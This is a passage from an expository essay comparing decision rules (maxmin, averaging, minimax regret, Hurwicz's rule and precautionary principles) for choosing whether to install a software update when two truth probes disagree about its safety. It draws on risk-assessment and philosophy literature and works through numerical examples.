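At L = 1, the pooled probability of 0.625 is above the threshold of 0.5, so a company that averages installs the update, while one that uses maxmin does not. Supporters of averaging can argue that maxmin counts the danger twice, because L already measures the damage a harmful update does, and maxmin adjusts for it again by replacing the pooled 0.625 with probe B's 0.30.

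If a company averages with equal weights, it installs whenever L is below about 1.67, but under maxmin it installs only when L is below about 0.43. Maxmin therefore leads to the same decisions as averaging with the cost of every miss multiplied by 3.9. If the company believes that misses are that costly, it can choose a higher L.

Scientists advising the US Environmental Protection Agency had a similar dispute in 1994 about cancer risks from air pollution. The National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* argues that estimates of risk should be as accurate as possible, and that officials should add caution when they decide what to do. If caution is built into the estimates instead, whoever picks the cautious assumptions in effect sets the policy.

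Adam Finkel defended the opposing view in the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. He argued that every estimate, even one presented as neutral, reflects some attitude towards the two possible errors. He also thought that officials cannot add a sensible safety margin until someone has worked out what the more alarming theories imply.

One of Finkel's own examples, however, fits averaging well. A traveller doesn't know whether the airline's ticket desk will have no queue or a 20-minute queue, and she allows for the long one. Finkel explains this by unequal costs, since missing the flight is much worse than waiting. Even if the chance of a long queue is only 10 percent, allowing the extra 20 minutes is worthwhile if missing the flight is worse than 180 minutes of waiting, because 0.1 × 180 equals 0.9 × 20. Averaging can therefore justify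 her caution without treating the long queue as certain.

Finkel also points out that a few high estimates can raise an average substantially. If two equally weighted probes put the probability of harm at 0.001 and 0.10, the average is about 0.05, or 50 times the lower estimate. An average of two equally weighted estimates is never less than half the higher one. Averaging gives much less protection when the probe with the high estimate has little weight, as with the lone dissenter on the committee of ten.

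The double-counting objection works only if the company has good reason to believe the pooled probability. A defender of maxmin can reply that L measures how bad the damage would be, while the disagreement between probes shows that nobody knows how likely it is. On this view, 0.625 just reflects the chosen weights, and replacing it does not count anything twice.

### Where the weights could come from

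The best source of weights is a small number of trusted labels on cases where the candidates disagree. Suppose the engineers spend a week taking apart another update, to which probe A gave 0.80 and probe B gave 0.40, and find that it is safe. Bayes' rule multiplies each probe's weight by the probability it gave to this finding, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

- probe A: 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40
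- probe B: 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20
- new weight on probe A: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 0.67

The pooled probability for the original update rises from 0.625 to 0.73. If the engineers had found the other update harmful, the multipliers would have been 0.20 and 0.60. Probe A's weight would have fallen to 0.25 and the pooled probability to 0.46, below the threshold at L = 1. So a single label could have reversed the decision. The calculation also avoids part of the problem that truth probes are not full theories of the world, because it requires only the probability that each probe assigns to the label.

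Labels on easy cases help much less. If both probes give a claim 0.97 and it proves true, their weights stay the same. More generally, Halpern and Leung (2013) note in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* that an observation is no evidence about which candidate is more credible if all of them give it the same probability.

Small differences in confidence can be misleading. If probe A gave 0.99 and probe B gave 0.95 to each of 100 safe updates, both would be right every time, yet Bayes' rule would multiply the odds in favour of probe A by about 62. Probe A would be better calibrated on these easy updates, but it might be tracking what an engineer would expect instead of what is safe. Halpern and Leung say that this kind of updating is appropriate only if the process that produces the observations stays the same, and moving from checkable to uncheckable claims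 may change that process.

The company could also use a rougher record of how often each probe was right when the probes disagreed. Charles Manski, an economist who studies decisions under uncertainty, questions how much such records prove. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), he notes that matching past climate well has not been shown to imply skill in predicting future climate.

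Manski also explains why the good record of averaged climate models is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging predictions gives a lower squared error than the separate models have on average, and this follows from algebra alone. The two probes show the same effect. If the update is safe, their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.49, which average 0.25, while the pooled probability has a squared error of 0.14. If the update is harmful, the probes' squared errors average 0.50, and the pooled probability's is 0.39. Pooling gives the lower error in both cases, so the improvement is no evidence that the weights are right.

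Without any labels, the company has to rely on a prior. Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how the company counts its probes. Manski describes a similar problem in climate research, where the models in a study usually come from whichever teams choose to take part. Suppose a search returns one probe like A and three slightly different probes that all score the update at 0.30. Weighting all four equally lowers the pooled probability to 0.46, and the company holds the update. Counting the three similar probes as one candidate brings the pooled probability back to 0.625.

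Another option is to favour the simplest probe, but Manski knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. A better prior might use Collin Burns's proposed test for spotting a probe that tracks human opinion, although that test is also a conjecture.

Averaging has an advantage once labels become available. A person who maximizes expected value never expects to lose from free information, because they can always ignore it. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that this is not true of maxmin. In the paper's example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. A person using maxmin would rather bet on "red or yellow", which has a two-thirds chance of winning, than on "black or yellow", which could have as little as a one-third chance.

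Suppose someone offers to reveal whether the drawn ball is yellow, and to let the person choose between red and black if it isn't. Once yellow is ruled out, the chance of black is between one third and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and two thirds, so maxmin favours black. The person can foresee that the news would make them abandon the bet they now prefer, so they refuse to hear it. Some defenders of these rules propose changing how beliefs are updated so that people keep to their original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs would then depend on payoffs that are no longer possible.

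### Minimax regret

A company that cannot justify any weights does not have to use maxmin. Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available. The idea goes back to Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage, and Manski recommends it for choosing policies when several theories fit the evidence. For the update, it works as follows:

- regret of an action under a candidate = the expected value of the best action under that candidate − the expected value of the action in question
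- choose the action whose largest regret is smallest

At L = 1, the figures are:

| Action | Value under probe A | Value under probe B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Holding forgoes 0.90 if probe A is right, and installing loses 0.40 if probe B is right. Installing has the smaller maximum regret, so the company installs. Under maxmin, the company would hold instead, because that rule scores holding at 0 and leaves out the 0.90 that holding might forgo.

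Averaging with equal weights also favours installing, and this is no coincidence. Suppose there are two options and two probes that favour different options, and the company cannot randomize. Let a be the advantage of installing under probe A, and b the advantage of holding under probe B. Then:

- The largest regret is b for installing and a for holding, so minimax regret favours installing when a > b.
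- With equal weights, installing has an average advantage of (a − b)/2 over holding, which is positive when a > b.
- The two rules therefore always agree, and both are indifferent when a = b.

A company that adopts minimax regret to avoid choosing weights thus acts, in this simple case, exactly as if it had chosen equal ones.

Minimax regret ignores how many probes take each side. If three more probes all scored the update at 0.30, equal weights would favour holding, but the largest regrets would still be 0.40 and 0.90. Ignoring the count protects the company from treating near-copies as separate evidence, but it also means that independent support for holding has no effect.

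Adding a third option can also change the result because, as Halpern and Leung note, regret depends on the best action available. Suppose the company could publicly warn other customers against the update, which would gain 2 if the update is harmful and lose 2 if it is safe. Under probe B the warning is worth 0.80, so the largest regret from installing rises to 1.20. The largest regret from holding stays at 0.90, and the largest regret from warning is 2.70. The company now holds, even though it rejects the option that was added. It would still install if it averaged with equal weights.

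Randomizing breaks the agreement too. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains that, with two options and real doubt about which is better, minimax regret always calls for randomizing when that is allowed. The company would install the update with a probability of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.40), or about 0.69, and its largest regret would fall from 0.40 to about 0.28. It could get a similar result by installing the update on 69 percent of its servers. But that benefit depends on damage growing in proportion to the number of servers updated, and it would disappear if a harmful update spread from one server to the rest.

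Halpern and Leung's rule multiplies the regret under each candidate by that candidate's weight, then picks the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Using the regrets in the table, the company would compare (1 − w) × 0.40 for installing with w × 0.90 for holding, which gives the same choice as averaging with those weights. If the engineers' label had lowered w to 0.25, the figures would be 0.30 for installing and 0.225 for holding, so the company would hold.

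Their definition of regret is slightly different, because it compares an action with the one that turns out to be best once the truth about the update is known. At L = 1, this definition still favours installing. At L = 1.5, with equal weights, the largest expected regret is 1.05 for installing and 0.95 for holding. The company would therefore hold, while averaging would still favour installing. The proof of agreement works only if regret is measured against the action that each probe's probabilities recommend.

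### Hurwicz's rule

In February 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between looking only at the worst case and looking only at the best. A person chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and scores each action as follows:

- score = λ × worst value + (1 − λ) × best value

With λ = 1 this is maxmin. For the update at L = 1, installing scores 0.90 − 1.30λ and holding scores 0, so the company installs if λ is at most about 0.69. The moderate ambiguity aversion in Buchak's beach example has the same form.

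| Rule at L = 1 | Install | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin (higher score wins) | −0.40 | 0 | Hold |
| Averaging, equal weights (higher score wins) | 0.25 | 0 | Install |
| Minimax regret (lower score wins) | 0.40 | 0.90 | Install |
| Hurwicz, λ = 0.5 (higher score wins) | 0.25 | 0 | Install |
| Hurwicz, λ = 0.8 (higher score wins) | −0.14 | 0 | Hold |

In this example, setting λ to 0.69 has the same effect as averaging the probes with 31 percent of the weight on probe A. A new label can change that weight, because the weight expresses how credible probe A is. But λ expresses how pessimistic the company chooses to be, and a new label gives the company no reason to become less pessimistic.

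Hurwicz was interested in all rules that use only the best and worst cases, not just this formula. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof that a few plausible conditions lead to such rules. The ranking of actions must be transitive, and an action that is at least as good as another in every case must rank at least as high. The ranking must not depend on which case has which payoff, or on whether two cases with identical payoffs are counted as one.

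Under these conditions, candidates in the middle have no effect. Adding a third probe with a score of 0.90 or 0.31 would not change the result of Hurwicz's rule, but it would change the equally weighted probability to 0.72 or 0.52. The conditions also conflict with the natural idea that an action is strictly better if it is never worse and sometimes better. This conflict probably comes from the requirement that switching payoffs between cases doesn't affect the ranking. That requirement makes sense for someone who knows nothing about the candidates, but not for a company with even one label that favours probe A.

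### Whether the weights are invented

Averaging is hardest to defend when the candidates agree on every case that people can check, because the company cannot use labels from those cases to correct its first guess at the weights. Halpern and Leung argue that having no idea which hypothesis is true is very different from believing that all are equally likely.

Their example is a delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs and broken either one cupcake or ten. Continuing gains 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are. Going back is worth 0, and counting the broken cupcakes first subtracts 4,999 from the payoff of whatever the robot does next. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the robot should count. It should continue without counting if the probability of one broken cupcake is 51 percent, and go back without counting if the probability of ten is 51 percent. A change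 of one percentage point, which nobody could justify, therefore changes the decision.

A pooled probability can also hide what the experts disagree about. Finkel criticized the Environmental Protection Agency for adopting a compromise between two incompatible theories of how dangerous a dioxin is. He thought that if the agency believed the existing estimate was probably too high, it could have openly loosened its standard instead. Both sides of the 1994 dispute agreed that officials should not receive only the average when one theory implies a serious risk and another implies almost none. The company can follow this advice by reporting both 0.95 and 0.30 and using their average, 0.625, only to choose an action.

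Maxmin also requires judgements about weight, because someone has to decide which probes belong in the candidate set. Halpern and Leung criticize unweighted sets for drawing a sharp boundary between what is possible and what isn't. The National Academies' appendix on scientific information also calls a sharp threshold for plausibility a mistake. Manski, who prefers rules without weights, accepts that the list of possibilities is subjective but insists it should not be arbitrary.

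The doubtful third probe's score of 0.10 forced a company using maxmin to hold at L = 0.4. If the company instead averages, splitting the remaining weight equally between probes A and B, the third probe needs about 65 percent of the weight to have the same effect. A mistake about whether to include the probe is therefore much less serious under averaging.

Averaging often needs only a rough judgement of how much weight each probe deserves, though it is still easier to judge whether a probe is credible enough to consider. At L = 1, the company installs if probe A deserves more than about 31 percent of the weight, a threshold that rises as misses become more harmful. Someone who thinks the right weight is anywhere between 40 and 80 percent need not be more precise. If the plausible range is 20 to 60 percent, the decision depends on which weight the company chooses, and without labels on the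 hard cases it has little basis for choosing.

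## Being cautious only when misses cost far more than false alarms

On a third view, maxmin, which judges actions by their worst case, is right only in some situations. A company that cannot justify its weights therefore has to work out whether it is in one of those situations before using the rule.

Philosophers usually discuss this view using maximin, which scores each action by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely, instead of its worst expected value. Installing the update could lose L and holding it is worth 0, so maximin favours holding for any L above 0, even if both probes give the claim a probability of 0.99. Maxmin expected utility is less strict because it uses the probes' probabilities. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, notes that the two rules coincide under complete uncertainty, when the evidence rules out no probability.

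### Gardiner's conditions

As a general rule, maximin gives poor advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 in good circumstances and 6 in bad ones with an option worth 15 in good circumstances and 5 in bad ones. Under maximin, one would choose the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The second option has the higher expected value whenever the probability of good circumstances is above one ninth.

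The political philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in a thought experiment where people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He regarded the rule as suitable only for special circumstances, and he described the features that make it reasonable. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on those features. It recommends maximin when four conditions hold:

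- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's own example appears in *‘We simply do not know’*, an article on regulation under uncertainty. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and another brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should take the second option, because an extra $50 matters little compared with being shot. If the first option had a 99.99999 percent chance of bringing the $100, and the second had the same chance of bringing the slap on the wrist, the first might be better.

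The article also considers the objection that the principle is trivial. If people can remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for $1, they don't need a principle to justify paying. Real disputes arise when caution means giving up a lot, and then the second condition fails. The article suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, and the probabilities are unknown. Maximin would require banning it, but a regulator who can easily bear a $10 million loss has good reason to allow it.

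### Checking the conditions against the two probes

The company knows more than Gardiner's first condition assumes. If either probe tracks the truth, the probability of harm is 0.05 or 0.70, but the company doesn't know how probable it is that probe A is the right one. The condition comes closest to holding when the probes agree on every case that people can check. It fails once engineers have labelled enough hard cases to estimate the probability that probe A is right.

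Whether the conditions about gains and unacceptable outcomes hold depends on the update, and the probes don't measure either. In the running example, both conditions amount to L being large, because the gain of 1 is then small compared with the possible loss. A cosmetic change to a hospital's patient database meets both conditions, since holding it back gives up little and a miss could destroy medical records, but the same change on a test machine doesn't. An urgent security fix fails the condition about gains, and holding it back may itself lead to an unacceptable outcome.

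Jonathan Aldred, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, interprets the condition about gains more strictly. On his reading, some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Such an outcome makes L effectively infinite, so averaging also favours holding, because even probe A, the more optimistic of the two, leaves a 5 percent chance of harm.

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, point out that the people in Rawls's argument also cannot revise their choice. If the company can restore the old version of its software within an hour, a miss may do very little harm, but the company cannot undo a leak of its customers' passwords. Steigleder et al. also object that Rawls could define two clear alternatives, whereas real climate policy decisions are messier and the precautions can be costly or dangerous.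 The company may likewise have options between installing and holding the update, such as a trial on one isolated server.

Almost everyone who defends a precautionary principle requires that the possible harm be plausible. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, lists several names for this requirement, including the "anti-paranoia requirement" and the "de minimis requirement", which is named after the legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. Defenders need the requirement because they often also hold that the greater the possible harm, the less evidence they need before acting. Without a minimum standard of evidence, a sufficiently terrible imagined harm would justify any measure.

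Hopster therefore requires a threat to meet the minimum standard before people may accept weaker evidence because of the harm it could cause. His example is the fear that 5G networks damage health. The feared harm is enormous, but the fear has no credible scientific basis, so it does not justify precautions.

This requirement determines which probes may block the company's update. Every candidate agrees with the past labels by definition, so the company could also ask for some independent reason to think that a probe responds to safety, such as success on hard cases from another source.

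It is still unclear what has to be plausible. Hopster describes a climate model that gives an 18 percent chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but the model itself may be inadequate. Probe B presents the same problem. It gives a 0.70 probability of harm, but if the company assigns it a weight of 1 percent, it adds only 0.007 to the pooled probability of harm. Hopster argues that defenders of precaution can combine doubt about the harm and doubt about the model into one judgement. A company without reliable weights can make at most a rough judgement, which resembles choosing the cut-off α in the harm bound.

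### How the decision changes with the cost ratio

Two of Gardiner's conditions amount to a large L, so we compare what each rule recommends as L rises. With the gain from a safe update set at 1, the threshold for the probability of the claim is L / (L + 1), which determines what each rule recommends in the limit.

| Cost ratio L | Maxmin | Averaging, equal weights | Probe A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
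| Below 0.43 | Install | Install | Install |
| 0.43 to 1.67 | Hold | Install | Install |
| 1.67 to 19 | Hold | Hold | Install |
| Above 19 | Hold | Hold | Hold |

Between 0.43 and 19, a company that averages needs a minimum weight on probe A before it installs:

- minimum weight on probe A = [L / (L + 1) − 0.30] / 0.65

The minimum is about 31 percent at L = 1, 69 percent at L = 3 and 94 percent at L = 10. So at L = 10, a company that averages should still hold the update even if it is 90 percent confident in probe A.

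A large cost ratio is a good reason for caution but little reason to choose maxmin over averaging, because the two usually lead to the same decision. With equal weights, maxmin changes the decision only when L is between 0.43 and 1.67, where a miss costs at most 1.67 times as much as a false alarm. That is far from the unacceptable outcome Gardiner had in mind. His conditions therefore mostly recommend the worst-case rule in cases where averaging would lead the company to the same decision.

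The band is wider if the company trusts probe A more. With 95 percent of the weight on probe A, averaging favours installing until L reaches about 11.1, while maxmin still favours holding from 0.43 upwards. The number of candidate probes also matters. If nine probes give a probability of 1 that the update is safe and a tenth gives 0.30, averaging with equal weights favours installing until L is about 13.3. Maxmin protects the company from a serious loss if the tenth probe is right, in line with the committee argument. The plausibility requirement matters most in this case, because the decision depends on whether the tenth probe should be able to overrule the other nine.

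Defenders of maxmin can also point to two practical advantages at high cost ratios. At L = 10, the company can hold the update without settling whether probe A deserves 40 or 80 percent of the weight. Maxmin also guards against overconfidence in one probe. Suppose a long record on easy cases persuades the company to put 97 percent of the weight on probe A. Averaging then favours installing at L = 10, with an expected value of about 0.24, even though the expected value is −6.7 if probe B is right.

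Risk avoidance explains some of the remaining disagreement. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) proposes it as an alternative to the precautionary principle that still counts the cost of precautions. If the company averages the probes equally and then squares the result, as in Buchak's beach example, installing is worthwhile only if L is below about 0.64. Maxmin would change the decision only if L is between 0.43 and 0.64.

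Buchak argues that people should be highly risk-avoidant when deciding for others. If they do not know how those others feel about risk, they should assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. The company would be in this position if its customers suffered most of the damage from a bad update. But she also thinks caution can be unreasonable. In one of her examples, someone values success as a musician ten times as much as success as a lawyer. She thinks choosing law would be too cautious if this person had a 98 percent chance of succeeding in music.

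### The smoke-detector principle

Averaging can itself justify a great deal of caution. Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who studies the evolution of the body's defences, used a smoke detector to explain why. People accept a detector that goes off when they burn toast, because a false alarm is briefly annoying and a missed fire can destroy their house. Nesse argued that natural selection has shaped defences such as panic and vomiting in a similar way. They do little harm compared with the dangers they protect against, so a well-adjusted defence will often respond when there is no danger.

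How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on the costs and on how common the danger is. Suppose the company has to judge 1,000 claims that an update is safe, and 10 of them are false. A check catches 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags one in ten of the 990 true claims, which makes 99 false alarms. With the cost of a false alarm set at 1, the totals are:

- installing everything: 10L
- holding back only what the check flags: L + 99

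The check avoids a loss of 9L and adds a loss of 99, so it is worth using only if L is above 11. The threshold for acting gives the same result. Of the 108 claims that the check flags, 99 are true, so a flagged claim is still true with probability 99/108, or about 0.917, which equals the threshold of 11/12 at L = 11.

Acting on this check is worthwhile only if the cost ratio L is above 11, even though the check is right about 90 percent of the claims of each kind, because false claims are so rare that false alarms outnumber catches by 11 to 1. If 100 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same check would catch 90 of them and raise 90 false alarms, so L would only have to be above 1. If only one claim were false, L would have to be above 111. The company may be able to estimate the base rate of false claims from past updates, even if it cannot tell which probe tracks the truth.

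Nesse's principle supports tolerating many false alarms by comparing expected costs, which requires some idea of how often the alarm is right. A smoke detector has a record of fires and burnt toast, whereas two probes that have never disagreed before have no record of what happens when they do. The principle therefore helps to justify a cautious threshold for acting, but not giving the worst candidate all the weight.

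### When any remaining doubt blocks action

When the cost ratio is very high, the check is no longer worth using. Holding back all 1,000 updates costs 990 in false alarms, whatever L is, because 990 of the updates are safe. Using the check costs L + 99, so holding everything back is cheaper once L is above 891. At L = 1,000, installing everything costs 10,000, using the check costs 1,099, and holding everything back costs 990, so the company would do best to stop updating its software.

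For a single update, the threshold is a probability of about 0.999 at L = 1,000 and 0.999999 at L = 1,000,000. Suppose probe A is certain that the update is safe and probe B gives it a probability of only 0.30. At L = 1,000, a company that averages the two probabilities can install only if it gives probe B less than about 0.14 percent of the weight. Few companies could justify so small a weight, so any remaining doubt about probe A blocks the update, and further evidence is unlikely to change the decision.

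Some versions of the precautionary principle have this result built in. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) describes strong versions under which the mere possibility of severe damage justifies measures against it, however unlikely the damage and however expensive the measures. One argument for such strictness relies on consent. The paper cites Petrenko and McArthur, who hold that playing Russian roulette with another person's head is wrong without that person's agreement, even if the chance of killing them is one in many millions. Steigleder and colleagues object that views of this general kind tend to forbid imposing any risk on others. Nearly every update to a shared server, for example, carries some small risk for people who have not agreed to it.

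A plausibility requirement prevents this paralysis, but a fixed cut-off can exclude a serious risk. Suppose the company ignores every probe with less than 1 percent of the weight, and probe B has 0.9 percent. At L = 1,000,000, probe B's objection accounts for an expected loss of about 6,300, compared with a possible gain of 1. Averaging would strongly favour holding, but a company that has excluded probe B may install. Hopster can reply that a 0.9 percent weight backed by good evidence is not far-fetched and should pass. The cut-off would then have to be much lower, and the company would have to judge very small weights, which it probably cannot estimate well.

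### Whether an exact precautionary rule is coherent

Gardiner's conditions leave a lot to judgement. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, considered more exact rules and argued that no version of the principle can guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes, meaning any outcomes bad enough to pass some cut-off. He proved two theorems to show that such rules conflict with conditions any reasonable decision rule should meet.

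Most of the debate concerns the second theorem, which uses the weakest precautionary condition. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the two conditions that matter most:

- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other act, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
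- Trade-off: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for this.

Peterson calls the trade-off condition "Archimedean". Boyer-Kassem illustrates it with a gamble that has four equally likely results, +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the expected value by 0.5, and moving 10 points from −10 to −5 raises it by 0.5, so the two changes cancel out.

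The precaution condition conflicts with accepting trade-offs when the option more likely to cause a catastrophe is also much more likely to bring a large benefit. Suppose update X has a 1 percent chance of destroying the company's data, a 90 percent chance of a small benefit and a 9 percent chance of a large one. Update Y has a 2 percent chance of destroying the data, a 9 percent chance of the small benefit and an 89 percent chance of the large one. If 2 percent counts as sufficiently more likely than 1 percent, the precaution condition rules out Y. Someone who accepts trade-offs will think a large enough benefit could make Y acceptable.

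Peterson's theorem also uses two standard conditions. Preferences must form a complete and consistent ranking, and an act that does at least as well as another in every circumstance must not rank below it. Because these conditions seem reasonable, he concluded that the precautionary condition was the faulty one.

Boyer-Kassem objected that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, but precaution often concerns cases where nobody can list them, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. He also rejected the trade-off condition, because the idea of precaution is that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to make up for them.

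Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's precautionary condition depends only on the probability of each act's most likely fatal scenario. He imagines a leaking nuclear reactor and two ways to repair it. With invented numbers, one repair kills the team in a single scenario with a probability of 10 percent, and the other kills them in eight scenarios with a probability of 4 percent each. Peterson's condition compares 10 percent with 4 percent and favours the second repair, although its total chance of killing the team is 32 percent. If someone describes the eight scenarios as one, the condition favours the first repair instead.

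Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that he could answer each objection. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, replied that Peterson had conceded the main point by accepting that the intuition behind the trade-off condition conflicts with precaution. Boyer-Kassem interprets the theorem as showing where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. Someone who never accepted the trade-off condition does not contradict themselves by violating it.

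Stewart extended the theorem to outcomes that people cannot compare, which Boyer-Kassem had doubted anyone could do. He assumes only that in any set of options, at least one is acceptable. Two options may both be acceptable because they are equally good, or because nobody can say which is better. His version also allows for uncertainty about likelihoods, since one event counts as at least as likely as another only if this holds under every probability distribution in a set. In the company's case, it would have to hold under both probes.

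Stewart's precaution condition rules out an act that is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe. His trade-off condition requires only that the more dangerous act be acceptable in at least one pair of acts. These two conditions contradict each other even without Peterson's other assumptions. The result also avoids an objection from the philosopher Daniel Steel, who doubted that anyone could say which benefit exactly offsets a given danger, because Stewart's trade-off condition doesn't require an exact offset.

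The reactor example no longer works either, because Stewart compares the total likelihood of the catastrophic outcome, which stays the same when one scenario is split into eight. His condition applies only to acts that each have a single catastrophic outcome, but he thinks any stronger precautionary rule would have to agree with it in those cases.

Even so, the generalization leaves Boyer-Kassem's interpretation largely intact. The proof takes only a few lines because the trade-off condition is close to being the negation of the precaution condition. Stewart adds that a strict defender of the precaution condition must say that no benefit could ever make the more dangerous act acceptable.

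Stewart also generalizes Peterson's first theorem, whose conclusion is easier to avoid. Suppose two updates each have a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. One has a 3 percent chance of destroying ten hospitals' records and a 1 percent chance of destroying one hospital's, and the other has these chances reversed. A rule based only on the total chance of catastrophe makes both updates acceptable, but intuitively only the one less likely to affect ten hospitals is acceptable. Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution could drop the requirement to treat equal chances of catastrophe alike.

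### What a defender can give up

The most direct response is to reject the trade-off condition. Stewart discusses a proposal by Paul Bartha and colleagues, under which people first avoid catastrophe and then maximize expected utility. Under this rule, the company would reject an update that made losing its data sufficiently more likely, whatever the update's benefits.

Maxmin expected utility violates the precaution condition instead. As long as L is finite, a large enough gain can outweigh any chance of harm. At L = 0.4, for instance, installing the update is the better choice under maxmin even though probe B gives it a 70 percent chance of being harmful. The impossibility results apply to stricter rules that treat an increased chance of catastrophe as decisive, so they are no objection to using maxmin with truth probes.

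A defender might keep a strict rule but ignore small differences in danger. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved that such a rule conflicts with transitivity if it also allows some weak trade-offs. Suppose an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe is too small to count, but 0.5 points is not. The company could move through five versions of an update, each adding a useful feature and 0.1 points of danger, and prefer each version to the one before. It would also prefer the original to the fifth version, so its preferences would be circular.

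Another option is to ignore any danger below a fixed level. Stefánsson showed that this preserves transitivity but prevents people from judging risks one at a time. They would have to evaluate together every policy or product they will ever consider, which he regards as impossible in practice. His results do not apply to complete ignorance, where people cannot say which of two outcomes is more likely. That exception hardly helps the company when both probes agree that one update is more dangerous than another.

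*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, uses examples from navigation to argue that precaution consists of many practices, each suited to a different stage of a decision, and it rejects the search for a single rule. The company could follow this approach by testing an update on one server, preparing a way to restore the old version and only then applying a rule to the probes' scores.

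Stewart suggests applying both kinds of reasoning in order. People first discard every option that is not the best under at least one candidate, then use maxmin to choose among the rest. When the probes disagree about the update, installing is best under probe A and holding is best under probe B, so both options survive the first step and the company holds under maxmin. This two-step rule can differ from maxmin alone when there is a third option. In the earlier example of two bets, one paying out if the update is safe and the other if it is not, maxmin selects an equal mixture. With probes A and B as the only candidates, the two-step rule discards the mixture because, under each probe, one of the unmixed bets is better.

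## Which probe counts as cautious depends on the action

So far, holding the update has been worth 0 whether or not the update is safe. Only installing could do harm, so the cautious choice was always to follow probe B, which gives the lower probability of safety. Once holding can also do harm, following probe B is no longer always the cautious choice.

Suppose the update comes with a warning that attackers are using a hole in the old software, which the update closes. If the update is genuine, the hole is real and holding costs the company 8. If the update is a fake designed to damage the servers, the warning is fake too, and holding costs nothing. With L at 10, the values are:

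| Action | Update is safe | Update is not safe | Expected value under A | Expected value under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install | +1 | −10 | 0.45 | −6.7 |
| Hold | −8 | 0 | −7.6 | −2.4 |

Installing is worst under probe B, and holding is worst under probe A. Which probe is cautious depends on the action, because a higher probability that the update is safe makes installing a better choice and holding a worse one.

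The cost threshold also falls. Holding back a safe update now forgoes a gain of 1 and adds a loss of 8, so G is 9. With L = 10, the company should install if the probability of safety is at least 10/19, or about 0.53, compared with about 0.91 when holding was harmless.

### Obeying the gloomiest probe

Maxmin compares the lowest value of each action across the probes, −6.7 for installing and −7.6 for holding, so the company installs. People often confuse maxmin with a simpler rule, which is to find the probe that gives the claim the lowest probability and take the best action under that probe. Here that is probe B, under which holding is better, so the company would hold, as it would under the any-objection rule. The rules agreed earlier only because holding had the same payoff in every case.

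A company that follows probe B ignores what holding would cost if probe A is right. At L = 10, it would install only if the hole cost more than about 22.3. The threshold is about 7.1 under maxmin, and 5 under minimax regret or equal-weight averaging.

The simpler rule also depends on the wording of the claim. In this example, "the company can safely do without this update" is true exactly when the update is not safe. If each probe's scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1, probe A gives the new claim 0.05 and probe B gives it 0.70. Probe A now gives the lower score, and acting on that score means installing the update. Rewording the claim does not affect maxmin, because the values of the two actions stay the same.

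The two scores that maxmin compares come from different probes. Installing scores −6.7 only if the probability of safety is 0.30, and holding scores −7.6 only if it is 0.95, so no single belief gives both scores. Maxmin chooses to install, but so would someone with a single belief that put the probability above 0.53.

Adding a third option can remove even that resemblance. Suppose the company could switch off its servers for a guaranteed loss of 6. Maxmin would choose the shutdown, because −6 is better than −6.7. But at any probability of safety, either installing or holding has an expected value of at least −4.2, so nobody with a single belief would switch the servers off. A defender of maxmin can reply that the company has no single belief, and that neither installing nor holding guarantees at least −6. Stewart's two-step rule would avoid the shutdown, because it first discards any option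 that isn't best under any of the candidates.

### Losses that no choice can prevent

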